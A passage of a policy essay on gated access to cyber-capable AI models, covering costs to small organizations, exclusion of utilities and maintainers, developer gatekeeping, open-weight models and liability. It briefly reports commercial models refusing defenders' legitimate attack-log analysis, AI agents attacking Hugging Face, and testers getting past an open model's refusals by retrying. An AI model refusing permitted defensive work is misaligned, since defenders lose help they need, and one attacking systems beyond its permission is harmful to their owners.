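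That is the best argument for public money. Aspen Digital compares securing critical infrastructure against these models to the established practice of reporting software flaws privately so that the maker can fix them first. Governments eventually supported that practice with legal protection and sometimes funding. The authors' employer runs communications networks and could benefit from such support, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, also want the US government to lead, because they consider the companies' own programmes too narrow.

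Developers should still pay something, since they earn revenue from every customer they admit. Charging them for each restricted model, at a rate that rises with the model's row in the table, would make them bear part of the cost of releasing more dangerous models. The fund could then audit a rural hospital and a large bank to the same standard, regardless of what either could afford.

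## Who is shut out, and who controls the gate?

A rural hospital may fail a maturity audit even if someone else pays for it. One person may look after all its computers, with nobody to review that person's work. A hospital like this fails because it is small, which may make an accident more likely but doesn't make its intentions any worse than a large bank's. Other organizations are shut out for reasons that have even less to do with risk.

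### Failing without being dangerous

Many security costs are much the same for a small company as for a large one. The Pentagon estimates that a small contractor's first outside assessment costs about $102,000, which is 5% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Nobody seems to have published what the AI access programmes cost applicants. The nearest figures are in CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, which reports that start-ups selling digital health products should plan for $75,000 to $250,000 in basic regulatory and security costs, and over $500,000 if the product needs FDA clearance. Those start-ups face medical rules that most applicants for a cyber model don't, so a typical applicant would probably pay less.

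Some rules put small organizations and people who work alone at a disadvantage. A testing firm with no accreditation or similar proof needs two certified testers to qualify for Red Team Access. A tester who works alone can't qualify that way, even after twenty years of testing banks' systems. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user, so a small company can't limit the model to its two security engineers, as good access control requires, unless it moves to an Enterprise or API account.

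Open-source software often has no organization behind it to assess. Nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026). A sole maintainer can't separate duties or have a colleague approve each change. Universities have more people, but their doctoral students come and go every year and often work on their own laptops. Red Team Access requires background checks and devices that the organization controls.

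Few organizations were admitted at first in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had only about 200 partners even after it expanded in June, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI chose a wider programme and argued in its cybersecurity action plan against limiting access to a small number of selected organizations. In April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). For comparison, the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems.

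Many of those left out had not failed any test. Corman (2026), who runs a project to protect water utilities, told Congress in May that Glasswing included no makers of industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and generators. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that industry representatives had complained about this at meetings and that some firms' applications were still in progress. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for cyber defence, had no access in April, while some other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It got full access in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

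Organizations outside the United States were also less likely to get early access. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that the first Glasswing group consisted mostly of large US firms. RUSI expects such exclusion to push other countries toward models that anyone can download, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

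### The defenders' dilemma

The organizations with the weakest security probably have the most flaws for a model to find. Until recently, a shortage of skilled attackers partly protected these organizations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an estimate that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, so attackers had reason to concentrate on valuable targets. AI makes attacks easier, so a small hospital with old software becomes worth attacking.

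The same weaknesses that make a model useful to the hospital also make it risky there. Suppose the hospital has a 10% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $5 million. If the model helped halve that chance, access would be worth $250,000 a year. But suppose the hospital, like the immature organizations in the earlier invented example, also has a 6% chance each year of a serious incident involving the model. At $4 million per incident, the expected harm is $240,000 a year, so access is barely worthwhile.

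That calculation assumes the hospital fixes what the model finds. If its staff have time to fix only a fifth of the flaws, and that brings a fifth of the benefit, access is worth $50,000, which is less than the expected harm. If a well-run security firm with a 1% chance of an incident uses the model on the hospital's behalf, the expected harm falls to $40,000. The benefit then exceeds the harm even if the hospital fixes no more flaws than before.

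Ee and Kraprayoon similarly argue, without the numbers, that a hospital or utility needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into systems that must keep running. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that such organizations often can't install every patch, so they need help working out which flaws matter and other ways to protect machines they can't update, such as disconnecting them from the internet.

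Skilled defenders can be shut out too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company's staff first sent the attack logs to commercial models for analysis. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could download and run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct around 17,600 events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

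Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is quick for an application but slow during an attack, so organizations should apply before they need access. A developer could also offer 72-hour emergency access, limited to analyzing an attack and monitored by the developer's staff.

### Do the workarounds reach them?

Individual access helps maintainers and independent researchers most directly. Anthropic accepts them for Defense Access if they show a government photo ID and, in some cases, take a live selfie. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym may decline to do this. Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and individuals on Anthropic's Pro plan can use Mythos models only by buying extra usage.

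Constrained products, such as Claude Security, require much less of the customer. But Claude Security scans the customer's own code, and a rural hospital buys nearly all its software. If the hospital's pumps have a flaw, the manufacturer has to fix it. Utilities also rely on manufacturers for fixes, which is why the absence of industrial control companies from Glasswing mattered so much to them.

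Managed services come closest to solving the dilemma, because the hospital doesn't have to apply for access or run a security team. In September, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models. The hospital still has to pay for them, and Ee and Kraprayoon warn that security companies have little incentive to design products for small, scattered customers. A firm that serves 300 hospitals is also an attractive target, so it should face a stricter test than any single hospital would.

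Developers have also offered money. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects, starting with a few large pilot grants, so a lone maintainer benefits only if one of those organizations chooses their project. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, which it aims for defenders to use within six months. It is prioritizing groups such as water and electricity utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, beginning in the United States.

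OpenAI's most relevant experience came after attacks on American water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. OpenAI says teams found and tested fixes while the water kept running, but it doesn't say how many utilities took part. The technical help may have mattered more than the credits, because credits pay for the model but not for an engineer to act on its findings. A utility that relies on the model will also need other funding when the subsidy ends.

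Besides controlling access to riskier tools, *Asymmetry by Design* recommends promoting lower-risk ones. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US health agency's programme, worth more than $40 million, to build automated patching tools for hospitals and test them on digital copies of hospital systems. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* proposes that the federal agency responsible for each sector arrange access for its smaller operators. Such an agency would know which utilities matter most, but it would still have to find competent people to run the model at those utilities.

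### The developer as gatekeeper

Anthropic sells Claude Security and also decides which other security companies may build Mythos into their products, some of which compete with its own. Anthropic writes the criteria, judges the applications and decides when to withdraw access. Many of its rules have good safety reasons, and there is no sign that it has used them against a competitor. But a competitor it refused would struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. Generic drug makers faced a similar problem before the CREATES Act.

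A developer that cares about profit will be tempted to go easy on large customers. It will also tend to neglect small applicants, because they bring in little money and take almost as long to check as large ones.

Still, no outsider could do the whole job as well as the developer, which usually sees the requests, can block an account within minutes, and knows about a new model's dangers before anyone else. The developer also suffers if a customer causes a disaster. These are strong reasons to let it suspend customers in an emergency, but weaker reasons to let it make the final decision on who gets access.

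A regulator could publish the criteria, hear appeals and use intelligence that developers lack. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider this intelligence a main reason for government involvement. But governments can also be slow and secretive. The administration, for example, has not published its criteria for trusted partners. Officials may also favour organizations for political reasons.

An independent certifier would spare applicants from proving the same things to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately. This would help small organizations most, since each application takes up a larger share of their staff's time. However, certifiers would compete for customers unless somebody assigned them to applicants. And if every developer accepted the same certificate, an unfit organization that fooled one certifier would get access to every restricted model.

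Insurers have their own money at stake, and they already ask applicants for cyber insurance about login security and backups. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, because the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor login. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer can also charge more instead of refusing coverage. In the invented example, covering the full $4 million of harm would cost at least $40,000 a year for a mature organization and $240,000 for an immature one. The higher premium would exclude the small hospital just as a failed audit would. Insurers also have no reason to care about harm that nobody traces to their customers, and they avoid covering catastrophes.

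Payment card companies agreed on one set of security rules for merchants that handle card data. The largest merchants need a detailed assessment, while small ones can often fill in a questionnaire. AI developers could agree on a similar standard fairly quickly, without waiting for a law. But the biggest companies might write rules that suit themselves, and competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse may break antitrust law. It would be safer for them to agree on the controls and let each developer decide whom to refuse, with appeals going to a panel that has no sales at stake.

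### If anyone can download a similar model

All these gates depend on nobody being able to get a similar model elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. If such a model can find the same flaws as the restricted one, criminals can download it while honest organizations are still applying for access.

Open-weight models now trail closed models by about half a year in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute compared the leading models in July for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By October the gap was six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, according to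 *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI. The two organizations use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

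Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if open models lag by six to seven months, they would have caught up in October or early November. The head start from that model may be over, although AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that spring's unusually large jump. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and gating those can still provide a head start.

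How much the time is worth depends on how fast defenders make repairs. If a utility has 300 serious flaws and can fix 20 a month, 180 will remain after six months, and a better model for finding flaws won't change that. Fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

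Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that the delay also holds back useful work and makes a developer's statements about its model harder to check. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers already have. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. Both are probably right about different defenders, because a rural hospital lacks the staff that let Hugging Face put an open model to work within days.

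Applicants refused under deployer gating can turn to open models instead. If a developer refuses the medical software firm, the firm can download GLM-5.3 and share its login as carelessly as before, and nobody outside will notice if a former contractor uses that login. A refusal may therefore leave the firm with a slightly weaker model and no monitoring. Developers should offer refused applicants a constrained product in the meantime. The argument applies less clearly to biology, because AISI's comparison covered only cybersecurity.

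*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that most models stay open, but that developers let only vetted researchers download the weights of models above certain danger thresholds. Its precedents are dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which share genetic and health data with approved scientists. For other researchers, it suggests online environments where they can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

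Verified downloads would help researchers who need to study a model's internals, but a single leak would permanently end the developer's control over who has the weights. If 500 approved recipients each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39% (1 − 0.999^500). A licence offers little protection after a leak. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The online environments are safer because the developer can close them. Neither measure stops a company from publishing its weights to everyone.

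### Punishing misuse instead

A simpler policy would let anyone use these models and punish those who cause harm. Extortion and breaking into computers are already crimes, and a victim can sue a careless company. Nobody would need to judge paperwork, and no developer could keep out a competitor.

This policy would also avoid many mistaken refusals. In the invented example, the audit turned away 340 of 1,000 applicants, but about 323 of those 340 would have had no serious incident that year. Under liability, a small hospital could use the model from the first day and would pay only if something went wrong.

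In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and rules imposed in advance. Liability works better when the people taking a risk understand it better than officials do, and it is usually cheaper to run because most people never go to court. Advance rules work better when those who cause harm couldn't pay for the damage, or would probably escape a lawsuit. The first two considerations favour open access to AI, since an organization knows its own systems better than an auditor can, but the last two favour gating.

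Suppose a start-up could spend $50,000 to cut its yearly chance of a serious incident from 6% to 1%. If each incident does $4 million of harm, this would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. But if investigators trace only half of all incidents, and the start-up has only $1 million to lose, the precautions would save it just $25,000 a year (5% × 50% × $1 million), which is less than they cost. A company that could pay the full $4 million would save $100,000, so it would take them. Compulsory insurance could give the start-up a similar incentive, because the insurer could offer a discount for good security, but small organizations would again have to pay the premium.

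Liability can also favour large companies. CPI argues that when it is unclear who is responsible for a medical AI's mistake, those with more money and better lawyers benefit. A rural hospital might decline a useful model because it couldn't afford a lawsuit, even one it would eventually win.

Punishment comes too late for the worst harms. A court can order a company to pay for a bank's lost data, but money can't contain an epidemic. The culprit may also never face a court. The Justice Department's suspect in the anthrax letters died before any trial.

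Liability is therefore a good substitute for a gate when a model can do only limited damage and the user can pay for the damage. For more dangerous models, liability can still give approved customers a reason to stay careful. OpenAI combines the two by vetting organizations for Daybreak and holding them liable without a cap for misuse of their credentials.
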